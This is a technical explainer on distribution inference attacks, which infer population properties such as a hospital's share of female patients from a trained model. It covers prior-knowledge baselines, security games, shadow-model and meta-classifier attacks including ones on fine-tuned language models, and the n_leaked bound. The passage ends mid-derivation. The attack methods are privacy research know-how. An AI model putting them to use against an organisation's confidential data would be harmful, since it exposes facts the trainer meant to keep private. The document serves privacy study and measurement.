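# Measuring what a trained model reveals about its data distribution: the attacker's prior knowledge and the leaked-sample baseline

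## What does a model reveal about its data distribution, and why does the attacker's prior knowledge matter?

Distribution inference means studying a machine-learning model to try to learn a statistical property of the population behind its training data. Much of the literature calls it property inference, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the two names as synonyms. The property is usually a proportion, such as the fraction of a company's customers who have low incomes. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, credit Ateniese and colleagues with identifying the threat. Ateniese's group worked out the accents of the speakers in a speech-recognition system's training data.

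Suppose a hospital trains and releases a classifier that predicts from a patient's record whether the patient will need to come back within a month. A rival hospital wants to know whether women made up 50% or 20% of the population that the training records came from, and is not interested in any particular patient.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on conversations between patients and doctors, setting the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70%. They then tried to recover that share from the text the models produced. They point out that a hospital with many HIV patients may fear stigma, and that a firm may not want competitors to learn that it mostly serves poor customers. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) still treated such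 inference as a current risk for medical models and looked for defences that do not require retraining.

### Records, fields and populations

Two better-known attacks go after individuals. In membership inference the attacker holds a particular record and asks whether it was in the training data. If every patient in the data had an infectious disease, a "yes" gives away a diagnosis. In attribute inference the attacker knows part of a record, perhaps a patient's age, postcode and treatment, and tries to fill in a field that is missing. Distribution inference has no such target. Suri and Evans put the difference this way: the other attacks concern the training *dataset*, while this one concerns the *distribution* from which someone drew the dataset. A thousand records from a population that is half female might happen to include 487 women. The rival wants the 50%, and the 487 matters only as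 a clue to it. (With large datasets the two nearly coincide, and Huang and colleagues simply define the target as the share in the dataset.)

This makes it awkward to call distribution inference a leak. A model that learned nothing about its data distribution would be useless, and Suri and Evans acknowledge at the outset that the attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical learning. Some researchers define privacy with this in mind. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr count whatever a model teaches about the population as utility. They limit privacy loss to what an attacker can learn about the training records that he could not have learned from other models trained on other data from the same distribution. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) likewise want models to reveal general patterns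 and keep individual ones private. On this view, the rival's discovery is a benefit of releasing the model.

The best-known defence of that view comes from a dispute over the US census. A working paper had objected that people could still predict a voter's ethnicity from name and address after the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect published results. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* with the example of a smoker, Mr. S. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can infer that his risk is high. They argue that the research did not violate his privacy, and that to claim otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

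That seems right about Mr. S, but it doesn't settle the case of the hospital, which has a grievance because its rival has learned a fact about one institution's intake, not a law of medicine. Huang and colleagues also observe that the properties people want to keep confidential often have little to do with the model's job; for example, a customer-service chatbot doesn't need to reflect its customers' incomes to answer their questions. The distinction isn't always clear, though. If readmission depends on sex, a good classifier has to learn something about sex. The same inference can also be welcome, since an auditor could use it to find out that a training set had too few women.

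Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that the "it's just science" argument holds only against an attacker who already knows the distribution fully. An attacker who knows less learns facts about the population from the model, and those facts can improve guesses about individuals whether or not they were in the training data. How much a model reveals therefore depends partly on what the attacker already knows.

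### The same success rate can mean nothing or a great deal

Suppose the rival has already read in the hospital's annual report that half the patients are women. The rival's "attack" on the classifier would then give the right ratio every time, but the rival would have learned nothing from the classifier.

Less extreme prior knowledge also distorts the score. Suppose the rival starts out 90% sure that the answer is 50% rather than 20%. It can guess "50%" without looking at anything and expect to be right nine times in ten. Seeing the record of one randomly chosen patient wouldn't change its best guess, whether the patient was a man or a woman, because a single record is too weak to overturn nine-to-one odds. The success rate of 0.9 therefore reflects only what the rival believed beforehand.

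Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy attacks, call this the main drawback of reporting raw success rates. They recommend comparing an attacker's success with a baseline: the success of someone with the same prior knowledge and no access to the model. The usual comparison, which cryptographers call the advantage, is

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{success rate} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

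so that 0 means no gain over the baseline and 1 means a perfect attack.

Correcting for the attacker's prior knowledge can eliminate an apparent result. Jayaraman and Evans compared published attribute-inference attacks with a rule that always guesses the most common value. In three of four settings, the rule did at least as well as three of the attacks. When the missing field was race in census data, the rule was right 78% of the time, while the three attacks were right at most 65% of the time.

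They also varied how much the attacker knew, and found that access to the model helped much more when the attacker knew little. Using Texas hospital records, they had each method pick the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic, and counted how many were. An attacker with 5,000 records from the same distribution and no model got 62% right. Full access to the trained model raised that to 64%, a difference within the noise. With only 50 records, the attacker got 24% right without the model and 50% with the same kind of access. The task was attribute inference, but they credited most of the gain to what the model reveals about the distribution.

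In the medical chat models of Huang and colleagues, the prior is inside the model. One of their attacks has the model write many patient messages and estimates the share of female patients by counting how many messages come from women. Before any medical training, Llama-1 already produced women 64% of the time. On versions trained only to produce the doctor's answers, the attack's estimate was off by 1.5 percentage points when the true share was 70%, 15.5 points when it was 50%, and 36.5 points when it was 30%. An attacker who ignored the hospital's data and always guessed 64% would have missed by 6, 14 and 34 points, which is more accurate in two of the three cases. The attack's estimates hardly reflected the medical data, and the estimate at 70% was accurate because that share is close to Llama-1's original 64%. When Huang and colleagues also trained the model on the patients' side of the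 conversation, which contains most of the clues to gender, the errors fell below 4 points at all three shares, which is evidence that the attack detected something the model had learned from the data.

Salem and colleagues suggest one way around the baseline problem, which is to make the attacker choose between two values that are equally likely by construction, so that blind guessing succeeds half the time. From here on, a fair coin toss decides whether the ratio in the hospital example is 50% or 20%. This fixes what the rival believes about the ratio before it attacks, but not what else it knows about patients, which also matters once it tries to attack.

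### What the rival can see, and what it compares it with

If the hospital offers the classifier only as an online service, the rival has black-box access. It can submit any records it chooses and read the predictions, which may be confidence scores or just labels. If the hospital distributes the classifier as a file, for example inside an app, the rival has white-box access and can read the parameters and follow every intermediate step of the computation. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing which public model the hospital started from. White-box access can make attacks much more accurate. When Nasr and colleagues used membership inference on a publicly available image classifier, they were right 54.5% of the time from its outputs alone, barely better than random guessing, and 74.3% of the time with white-box access.

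The rival can't read the proportion of women directly from the model's predictions or parameters, so it needs something to compare them with. The standard solution is to train shadow models. The rival collects its own patient records, assembles some training sets that are 50% female and others that are 20% female, trains a model on each, and looks for differences between the two groups of models. Often it trains another classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell the groups apart. It then checks which group the hospital's model resembles.

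This can take a lot of compute. For their most demanding attack, Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models per candidate ratio. Huang and colleagues used only five or six language models at each of seven ratios and compared how often particular words appeared in their output. "Her" and "female" became more frequent as the share of women rose, while "his" became less frequent. In the models trained only on doctors' answers, the more informative words included "ovaries" and "spotting".

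In practice, shadow models also require prior knowledge, because the rival's records have to resemble the hospital's. Huang and colleagues assume that the women in the two collections are alike, that the men are too, and that only the ratio of women to men differs. If the ratio also matched, they note, the problem would be trivial, since the rival could count the women in its own files. Assuming such a close match makes experiments easier, but it gives the rival somewhat better records than a real attacker would probably have.

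### One leaked record

When the two ratios are equally likely, the natural score is distinguishing accuracy (ω), the probability that the attacker names the right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. But ω alone can't compare attacks on different pairs of ratios. As Suri and Evans remark, 0.2 and 0.9 should be easier to tell apart than 0.2 and 0.3, and most earlier work had tested widely separated pairs, often with one ratio at 0 or 1.

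Total variation distance puts a number on how far apart two distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible observations $x$, it is

$$\delta(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no observation in common. It equals one minus the overlap between them. For a yes-or-no property, it is the absolute difference between the ratios, as *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) shows in an appendix.

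This distance fixes the best accuracy that anyone can reach. An attacker who sees $x$ can do no better than name whichever distribution makes $x$ more probable. With even odds, that strategy is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \max(P(x), Q(x))$. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so the sum comes to $1 + \delta$, and

$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta(P,Q).$$

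Suppose that instead of the classifier, the rival gets one patient record drawn at random from the training population. The rival should guess "50%" if the patient is a woman and "20%" if the patient is a man. When the true share of women is 50%, the patient is a woman half the time, so the rival is right with probability 0.5. When the true share is 20%, the patient is a man, and the rival is right, with probability 0.8. The average is 0.65. The formula gives the same result, since the distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65. The patient's age and diagnosis don't help the rival, because under the matching assumption they are distributed the same way among women in both populations, and likewise among men.

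An attack on the classifier that is right 65% of the time therefore does as well on this question as one leaked record would. How that accuracy compares with a leaked record depends on the pair of ratios. One record separates 0.2 from 0.9 with accuracy 0.85, so an attack at 0.65 does worse than a single record on that pair. The same attack accuracy would be better than one record for 0.2 against 0.3, where a record gets only 0.55. Suri and Evans propose a measure based on this idea, n_leaked, which expresses an attack's success as the number of records from the training distribution that would have served the attacker equally well.

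Counting past one record takes more care, because total variation distances do not add up. A second record from the hospital raises the distance from 0.3 to 0.39, nowhere near 0.6. A different quantity does add up. Kullback–Leibler divergence asks how much more probable a record is under its true distribution than under the alternative, takes the logarithm, and averages over the records that the true distribution produces. Two independent records carry exactly twice the divergence of one. (It is lopsided: swapping the two distributions generally changes the value.)

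Known inequalities turn a divergence into an upper bound on the distance, and hence on accuracy. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists the common ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For one hospital record, this bound is 0.31, close to the true distance of 0.3. For two records, it is 0.44, while the true distance is 0.39. From eleven records on, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound never exceeds 1, so it is safer for many records, but for one record it is looser than Pinsker's, at 0.42. Suri and Evans base their count of leaked records on Bretagnolle–Huber.

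## How can the attacker's knowledge be written into a formal definition?

Before comparing an attack with a number of leaked records, one has to state exactly what the attacker knew at the start. Privacy researchers usually do this with a game, an idea borrowed from cryptography. A game is a random experiment with two players, a challenger and an attacker. The challenger sets up the experiment, keeps one fact secret and gives the attacker a fixed list of things, and the attacker then guesses the secret. Everything on the list counts as prior knowledge, and the attacker has to get anything else from the model. Salem and colleagues trace the use of games in machine learning privacy to work by Wu and colleagues in 2016. They complain that later authors wrote so many slightly different games for the same attack that their results became hard to compare.

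### A coin flip over one record

Suri and Evans modelled their definition on the membership inference game that Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) set out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. The challenger draws *n* records from a distribution *D*, trains a model on them and flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a training record at random, and on tails it draws a fresh record from *D*. The attacker receives this record, the model, *n* and *D*, and guesses how the coin landed. Its score, called the advantage, is twice its probability of guessing correctly, minus one.

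The definition gives the attacker *D*, even though nobody knows the full distribution of hospital patients. The purpose is to make that knowledge useless for guessing the coin. The record that the attacker receives follows *D* whichever way the coin falls, so the attacker can't learn anything about the coin from the record and *D* without the model.

This depends on allowing the fresh record to be identical, by chance, to one in the training set. Others have excluded such repeats, and Salem and colleagues give an example of the problem this causes. Suppose half the records in a population are identical. That common record is almost certain to be in any training set, so if repeats are excluded, it is almost never the challenge record when the coin lands tails. An attacker that answers "heads" when it sees the common record and "tails" otherwise gets an advantage of nearly 0.5 without looking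 at the model. Humphries and colleagues drew the training set and the challenge record from different distributions. Salem and colleagues proved that this membership game actually combines membership inference and distribution inference.

For attribute inference, Yeom and colleagues also considered scoring the attacker against the best guess someone could make from *D* without the model. They set that version aside because a model that has only learned a general trend still improves the attacker's guesses, and they held that such gains come from patterns that already existed in the population. That argument doesn't apply when the attacker wants to learn the pattern itself. Distribution inference needs a different definition of what the attacker knows, because the distribution of the training data, which the membership attacker is given, is now the secret.

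### Mixing two sub-populations

One way to divide it is to let the attacker know what women's records look like and what men's records look like, and hide only the proportions. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar did this in *Property Inference from Poisoning*. Take any yes-or-no property of a record, such as whether the patient is a woman. Let $D_+$ be the distribution of records that have the property and $D_-$ the distribution of records that lack it. A population in which a share $\alpha$ of the records has the property is then the mixture

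$$D_\alpha = \alpha\, D_+ + (1-\alpha)\, D_-.$$

A record drawn from $D_\alpha$ is a woman's with probability $\alpha$ and a man's otherwise. The attacker can sample freely from $D_+$ and $D_-$. It knows that $\alpha$ is either $\alpha_0$ or $\alpha_1$, but not which value describes the training data.

In one example, a company trains a spam filter on its internal email. An outsider wants to know how much of that email is negative in tone, because a lot of negative email near the end of a financial quarter may mean poor results. Anyone can collect samples of positive and negative email elsewhere, but the proportions inside the company are confidential.

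Chase and colleagues built their game for a stronger attacker, one that may "poison" the training set by contributing some of the records. Setting its contribution to zero gives the plain version. With control of roughly a tenth of the training data, their attacker was right more than 90% of the time in all their experiments. One of the properties they tested was a random bit that they had attached to each record, on which an earlier white-box attack without poisoning did barely better than a coin flip. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the game also specifies what the attacker may do.

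Their description is inconsistent about whether the target is a property of the dataset or of the distribution. They first describe it as the share of records with the property in the training set, but their game draws the training set from $D_\alpha$, so that share varies a little by chance. With a thousand records and $\alpha = 0.5$, the share of women in the training set will usually fall within about three percentage points of 50%. This variation hardly matters for telling 50% from 20%, but it would matter for telling 50% from 52%. In *SNAP* (2022), a later paper on poisoning attacks, the challenger puts in the exact fraction.

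### The distribution inference game

A mixture of this kind only handles properties that each record has or lacks. Suri and Evans also wanted to cover properties that depend on how the records connect, such as the average number of links per node in a graph. General privacy frameworks such as Pufferfish could already express secrets about whole populations, but Suri and Evans wanted a simpler definition aimed at attacks. They presented a first version in a workshop paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*.

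Their game has three public ingredients: a base distribution *D* of labelled records and two functions, $G_0$ and $G_1$, that each take a distribution and return an altered version of it. In the hospital example, *D* is the distribution of patient records in general, each labelled with whether the patient came back within a month. $G_0$ sets the share of women to 50% and $G_1$ sets it to 20%, and both leave the distribution of records within each sex unchanged. (If half the patients in *D* are already women, $G_0$ changes nothing.) The game then runs as follows.

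1. The trainer, here the hospital, flips a fair coin *b*, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. It draws a training set *S* from $G_b(D)$. If *b* is 0, the records come from a population that is half female; if *b* is 1, from one that is 20% female.
3. It trains the readmission classifier *M* on *S*.
4. The attacker, here the rival hospital, gets access to *M*.
5. The rival applies some procedure *H* to *M* and announces its guess, $\hat b = H(M)$.

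*H* may be a meta-classifier trained using hundreds of shadow models, or it may be very simple. In the simplest attack Suri and Evans tried, the rival would run the classifier on two sets of patients, one 50% female and the other 20% female, and guess the ratio of the set on which the classifier was more accurate.

The attacker's advantage, written out in full, is

$$\text{Adv}_H = \big|\Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 0]\big|.$$

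The advantage is the absolute difference between how often the attacker says "20%" when that is true and how often it says so when it isn't. An attacker that ignores the classifier says "20%" equally often in both cases and scores 0. An attacker that is always wrong scores 1, because reversing its answers would make it always right. For any attack that does better than guessing, the advantage is $2\omega - 1$, where $\omega$ is the distinguishing accuracy, so an attack that is right 65% of the time has an advantage of 0.3.

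That is also the total variation distance between the two ratios, for which one leaked record gave an accuracy of 65%. The best possible accuracy is 1/2 plus half the distance, so the best possible advantage equals the distance. In the game, the attacker observes a trained model, so no procedure *H* can have an advantage greater than the total variation distance between the distribution of models trained on half-female data and the distribution of models trained on 20%-female data. Nobody can compute that distance for a realistic neural network, so experiments report what particular attacks achieve.

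The definition needs the coin flip to be meaningful, even though no hospital picks its patients that way. For any particular hospital in the example, either the attacker that always answers "50%" or the one that always answers "20%" is right every time, without having learned anything. Salem and colleagues warn against games that such a hard-coded answer could win. They also note that a fair coin is a cautious choice, because the advantage at even odds is an upper limit on the advantage at any other odds, after correcting for the higher baseline. The example of the rival that was already 90% sure of its answer is consistent with this, since one leaked record gives an advantage of 0.3 at even odds and none at nine to one.

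The mixture definition is a special case, in which $G_b$ turns *D* into the mixture with weight $\alpha_b$. Suri and Evans make this point, but their equation identifies $G_0(D)$ and $G_1(D)$ with $D_-$ and $D_+$. That looks like a slip, since the candidates are mixtures of $D_-$ and $D_+$. Candidates can also differ in many ways at once. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to know whether a hospital trained its sepsis classifier mainly on intensive-care patients or on emergency patients. The intensive-care patients are older, sicker and more likely to have a positive label.

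Salem and colleagues show that naming two distributions directly, without the transforming functions, gives an equivalent game. Suri and Evans prefer the functions because they show that both distributions are derived from *D*. Anyone who has *D* can therefore rebuild both, so neither is a secret.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

The attacker knows *D*, $G_0$ and $G_1$. In June 2026, Naidu still called this the standard assumption in the field. In their version of the same game, Salem and colleagues add the training algorithm and the size of the training set. Most attacks need the algorithm, because a shadow model is a useful comparison only if the attacker trains it roughly as the hospital trained its own model. The attack that only compares accuracy on two sets of patients doesn't need it. Chase and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that parties who pool their data have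 a right to know how the others will process it, and that hiding an algorithm is poor protection because outsiders can often work it out.

The attacker doesn't know the result of the coin flip and has never seen the training records. If it could read them, it could count the women directly. Suri and Evans also don't assume that it knows how the trainer collected the data.

$G_0$ and $G_1$ are public, but the attacker also defines them according to what it wants to test, which is more informative about real attacks. The two ratios are the rival's hypotheses. Perhaps it chose 50% because most general hospitals are close to that, and 20% because it suspects that this one treats mostly military veterans. The game guarantees that one of the hypotheses is correct, but in a real attack the true share might be 37%, and the rival's procedure would still output 50% or 20%. Accuracy measured in the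 game doesn't account for this possibility, so the rival can't use it to judge how far to trust the answer.

Nobody can write down *D* when it is the distribution of patient records or photographs. Suri and Evans say that for complex real data, a sample is usually the only way to represent knowledge of a distribution. In their experiments, an attacker that "knows *D*" therefore holds a separate set of records. They divided each dataset between attacker and trainer with no overlap, and each side adjusted its own part to produce the ratios it needed. In the census experiments on the share of women, each side worked with 3,200 records. In the experiments on celebrity photographs, the attacker had 22,000 photographs and the trainer had 36,000.

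Keeping the two sets apart affects the results. If the attacker's shadow models share training records with the target, they may resemble it for that reason, and the attack can succeed by recognising the dataset instead of the distribution. When Suri and Evans copied the experimental designs of earlier papers, their meta-classifier matched the accuracies in those papers. It did significantly worse with separate records, freshly drawn training sets and equal dataset sizes, so some of the earlier success had come from the experimental set-up.

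Even so, an attacker with a sample of 3,200 records can only estimate the base distribution *D*, while the formal game assumes the attacker knows it perfectly. The notation has no symbol for the quality of that estimate. This quality matters, because Jayaraman and Evans's attacker gained much more from the model when holding 50 records than when holding 5,000. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (2026) fills the corresponding gap in a membership game with an explicit term, aux(*P*), for whatever information about the population *P* the attacker receives. Each choice of aux(*P*) defines a different threat model. The distribution inference game could do the same, with aux(*D*) in place of *D*.

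The gap may be harmless for some purposes. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) contains a proof, for one membership game, that an attacker that would otherwise need the exact mean of a distribution can use fresh samples instead, with only polynomial overhead. The argument doesn't directly carry over to distribution inference, because the samples come from the training distribution and so reflect its parameter. A membership attacker may draw as many of these samples as it likes, but in the hospital example each one would count as a leaked record, and the rival may sample only from the public *D*.

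### More than two candidates

Suri and Evans's definition covers a choice between two particular distributions, both of which the attacker must know in advance. They concede that real prior knowledge may not come in that form. One could play several games to cover more candidate distributions, but the definition does not directly cover an attacker that estimates the share of women as a number. A rival would most naturally want that estimate, and Suri and Evans made such estimates themselves in other experiments in the same paper.

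Other papers loosen the restriction in different ways. In *SNAP*, the attacker starts without any candidate ratios and searches step by step for the true one, using the model's answers to decide where to look next. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024), the secret can take any of *m* values. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about why models leak facts of this kind, gives the most general version.

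They replace the coin with an index *r* from a set *R*, which may be infinite. Each *r* has its own distribution, $D^r$. The trainer picks *r* uniformly at random, draws a training set from $D^r$ and trains the model, and the attacker answers with an estimate $\hat r$. Whoever sets up the game also chooses a function $d(r, \hat r)$ that measures how far off the estimate is. It need not be symmetric, so it could penalise overestimates more heavily than underestimates. The advantage is the reduction in average error that the model makes possible:

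$$\text{Adv}_H = d_0 - \mathbb{E}[d(r,\hat r)], \qquad d_0 = \min_{r'} \mathbb{E}[d(r,r')].$$

Here $d_0$ is the average error of the best single guess anyone could make without the model. Salem and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, while Yeom and colleagues decided against it for attribute inference. Their objection does not apply in this setting, because the attacker should get credit for finding a pattern in the population.

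With two candidates, *R* contains 0 and 1, and *d* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A blind guess is wrong half the time, so $d_0 = 1/2$. An attack with accuracy $\omega$ has an average error of $1 - \omega$, so its advantage is $\omega - 1/2$. Hartmann and colleagues say this recovers the earlier definition up to a sign, but the advantage is also half the size. The attack that is right 65% of the time scores 0.15 here and 0.3 in the game of Suri and Evans. Anyone comparing advantages across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

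Now let the index be the share of women itself, $\alpha$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival has no model and guesses *g*. Its average absolute error is

$$\mathbb{E}|\alpha - g| = \int_0^g (g-\alpha)\,d\alpha + \int_g^1 (\alpha-g)\,d\alpha = \frac{g^2 + (1-g)^2}{2},$$

which is smallest at $g = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. With squared error instead,

$$\mathbb{E}(\alpha-g)^2 = \frac{1}{12} + \left(g-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

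and the best guess is again 1/2, with an average error of 1/12. So an attack has to achieve an average absolute error below 0.25, or a squared error below about 0.083, before it shows that the model revealed anything. Hartmann and colleagues use the figure of 0.25 this way in their own experiments, where they attacked 1,024 models with values of *r* spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Suppose an attack on the hospital's classifier is always off by exactly five percentage points. It removes 80% of the blind guesser's error if *d* is absolute error (0.25 falls to 0.05) and 97% if *d* is squared error (0.083 falls to 0.0025). A percentage like this therefore means little unless the reader also knows which *d* was used.

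The range of possible ratios matters even more. Few general hospitals have a patient population that is 5% or 95% female. If the rival knows that the share lies between 40% and 60%, and considers every value in that range equally likely, the baseline for absolute error drops from 0.25 to 0.05. The attack that is always five points off then has an advantage of zero, because guessing 50% every time gives the same average error. In general, for a range of width *w*, the baselines are $w/4$ for absolute error and $w^2/12$ for squared error. A baseline of 1/4 is correct for a rival that knows nothing about hospitals, but it overstates the advantage of attacks by anyone who knows more.

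The uniform draw can still represent an attacker with uneven beliefs, say one that thinks 50% likely and 30% only possible, because *r* is just a label. It can be a hospital's rank when all hospitals are ordered by their share of women, with *d* measuring the difference between the shares at two ranks. If most hospitals are close to 50%, most ranks then correspond to shares close to 50%, and $d_0$ shrinks accordingly. Hartmann and colleagues explicitly allow *d* to compare the distributions instead of their labels. Their attacker no longer has to commit to two ratios, but it must still know $D^r$, the distribution of patients, exactly at every ratio.

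### Testing whether one person contributed

Hartmann and colleagues also apply the game to individuals. Suppose someone wants to know whether an acquaintance is in a database of cancer patients, which holds each patient's weight and blood pressure from many different days. In ordinary membership inference, the attacker would need the exact measurements. A more realistic attacker can judge the person's weight by eye and guess the blood pressure from that weight and the person's fitness, allowing for day-to-day variation. This attacker knows roughly the distribution of the person's records, but none of the records themselves.

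In distributional membership inference, each of *n* parties has its own distribution and its own set of records. One candidate training set combines the records of all *n* parties, and the other leaves out the target party's records. The trainer uses one of the two sets, and the attacker has to say which. If another party has the same distribution as the target, the answer doesn't settle whether the target contributed, because the attacker can't use the model to distinguish between them.

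*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as the ordinary ratio problem with one ratio set to zero, so the attacker must decide whether none or some of the training records come from the target. *SNAP* has a closely related case, "property existence", in which the attacker asks whether any training records have a given property.

Leaving a party out also makes the training set smaller, which gives the attacker a clue unrelated to the content of the party's records. In a simulation by Hartmann and colleagues, four parties had 512 records each, so the model's training set had either 2,048 records or 1,536. Their attack still beat guessing on a model that ignored the one feature whose relationship to the label differed between the parties, and they note that it could exploit the difference in size. Salem and colleagues prevent this in their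 version of the game by having the trainer include either the target's records or the same number of records from another, randomly chosen person.

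## How is an attack's success converted into a number of leaked records?

Suppose the rival's attack on the readmission classifier identifies the right ratio 90% of the time. Suri and Evans convert that accuracy into leaked records by imagining a second attacker who never sees the classifier. This attacker receives *n* patient records drawn at random from the training distribution and uses the best possible statistical test to decide whether the ratio is 50% or 20%. Its accuracy rises with *n*. The attack's n_leaked is the *n* at which a formula for the upper limit on this accuracy reaches 90%, about 2.2 in this case.

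Statisticians usually start with a target accuracy and look for the number of records needed to reach it, called the sample complexity. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of samples for which the two error rates add up to less than some constant, such as 1/10. In the hospital example, the two errors are answering "20%" when the truth is 50% and answering "50%" when it is 20%. If both proportions are equally likely, a total of 1/10 means 95% accuracy. Suri and Evans use the accuracy the attack reached as the target.

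Suri and Evans use the imagined attacker only as a yardstick. It is the most powerful attacker possible, one that can reconstruct training records perfectly from the model. They don't expect anyone to do this, and they point out that a distribution inference attack can succeed with high confidence without reconstructing a single record. An n_leaked of 2.2 therefore means that the rival has inferred the share of women about as well as the imagined attacker could with two patients' files. It doesn't mean that two files got out, and the rival hasn't learned anyone's age or diagnosis.

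### Two candidate ratios

The derivation starts from the accuracy limit given earlier, one half plus half the total variation distance. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about checking human annotators' work, credits an equivalent result to Lucien Le Cam. The likelihood-ratio test reaches this limit by choosing whichever candidate makes the data more probable.

For *n* records, the relevant distance is between two distributions over whole batches of *n* records:

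$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\delta\big(G_0(D)^n,\, G_1(D)^n\big).$$

This also limits attacks on models. The hospital computes its classifier from its training records, so nobody can learn more about the ratio from the classifier than from the full set of records. Suri and Evans therefore state their lemma as an upper bound on how well anyone can distinguish models trained on *n* records.

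A computer can calculate the batch distance for any particular *n*, but the distance has no simple expression that can be solved for *n*. Suri and Evans replace it with a larger quantity that has one.

**Only the attribute matters.** Under candidate *b*, the mixture of women's and men's records gives record *x* the probability

$$\rho_b(x) = \alpha_b\, p(x\mid 1) + (1-\alpha_b)\, p(x\mid 0).$$

Here $p(x\mid 1)$ and $p(x\mid 0)$ are the distributions of women's and men's records, which are the same under both candidates. If *x* is a woman's record, the term for men is zero, and $p(x\mid 1)$ cancels when one candidate's probability is divided by the other's. If *x* is a man's record, $p(x\mid 0)$ cancels. So

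$$\frac{\rho_0(x)}{\rho_1(x)} = \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1} \ \text{ for a woman}, \qquad \frac{\rho_0(x)}{\rho_1(x)} = \frac{1-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_1} \ \text{ for a man}.$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, each woman's record multiplies the odds of the 50% hypothesis over the 20% hypothesis by 2.5, and each man's record multiplies them by 0.625. An attacker holding a batch of records therefore needs only the number of women in it.

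The imagined attacker therefore also needs much less prior knowledge than the real one. To read leaked records, it only has to know the two ratios and needs no shadow models.

Suri and Evans prove a slightly more general statement. Taking $\alpha_0 > \alpha_1$, they subtract one weighted density from the other and find

$$\alpha_1\rho_0(x) - \alpha_0\rho_1(x) = (\alpha_1-\alpha_0)\,p(x\mid 0) \le 0,$$

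so the likelihood ratio never exceeds $\alpha_0/\alpha_1$. This holds even when the record doesn't settle the attribute. One of their datasets consists of X-rays of hands, and an X-ray may only make it more or less likely that the patient is female. The likelihood ratio then falls somewhere between the values for a certain woman and a certain man.

**From the ratio to a divergence.** Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. Hence

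$$D_{KL}\big(G_0(D)\,\|\,G_1(D)\big) \le \log\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}, \qquad D_{KL}\big(G_1(D)\,\|\,G_0(D)\big) \le \log\frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}.$$

In the hospital example, the two bounds are 0.92 and 0.47, while the divergences are 0.22 and 0.19, so this step gives a simple formula but loses some precision.

Because divergence adds up over independent records, the bounds for a batch of *n* records are *n* times as large.

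**From the divergence back to accuracy.** The remaining ingredient is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which has a short proof. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, adapts one from a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, the sum of $\max(P,Q)$ over all outcomes is $1+\delta$, as shown earlier, and the sum of $\min(P,Q)$ is $1-\delta$. Therefore

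$$1-\delta^2 = \Big(\sum_x \min(P,Q)\Big)\Big(\sum_x \max(P,Q)\Big) \ge \Big(\sum_x \sqrt{P\,Q}\Big)^2 \ge e^{-D_{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the smaller of two numbers times the larger is just their product. For the last step, note that $\sum\sqrt{PQ}$ is the average of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ over outcomes drawn from *P*. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and the average logarithm of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ is $-D_{KL}/2$. Squaring gives the exponential on the right. Rearranged, the result is

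$$\delta \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D_{KL}}}.$$

Now put in the first bound on the divergence, $n\log(\alpha_0/\alpha_1)$. The exponential becomes $(\alpha_1/\alpha_0)^n$, and

$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0}\Big)^n}.$$

The other bound gives the same expression with $(1-\alpha_0)/(1-\alpha_1)$ in place of $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$. Both ceilings hold, so the lower one is the one to use, and that is the one with the larger fraction inside the root. Writing min α and max α for the smaller and larger of the two ratios, so that it no longer matters which candidate has which label, the fraction is

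$$r = \max\left(\frac{\min\alpha}{\max\alpha},\ \frac{1-\max\alpha}{1-\min\alpha}\right).$$

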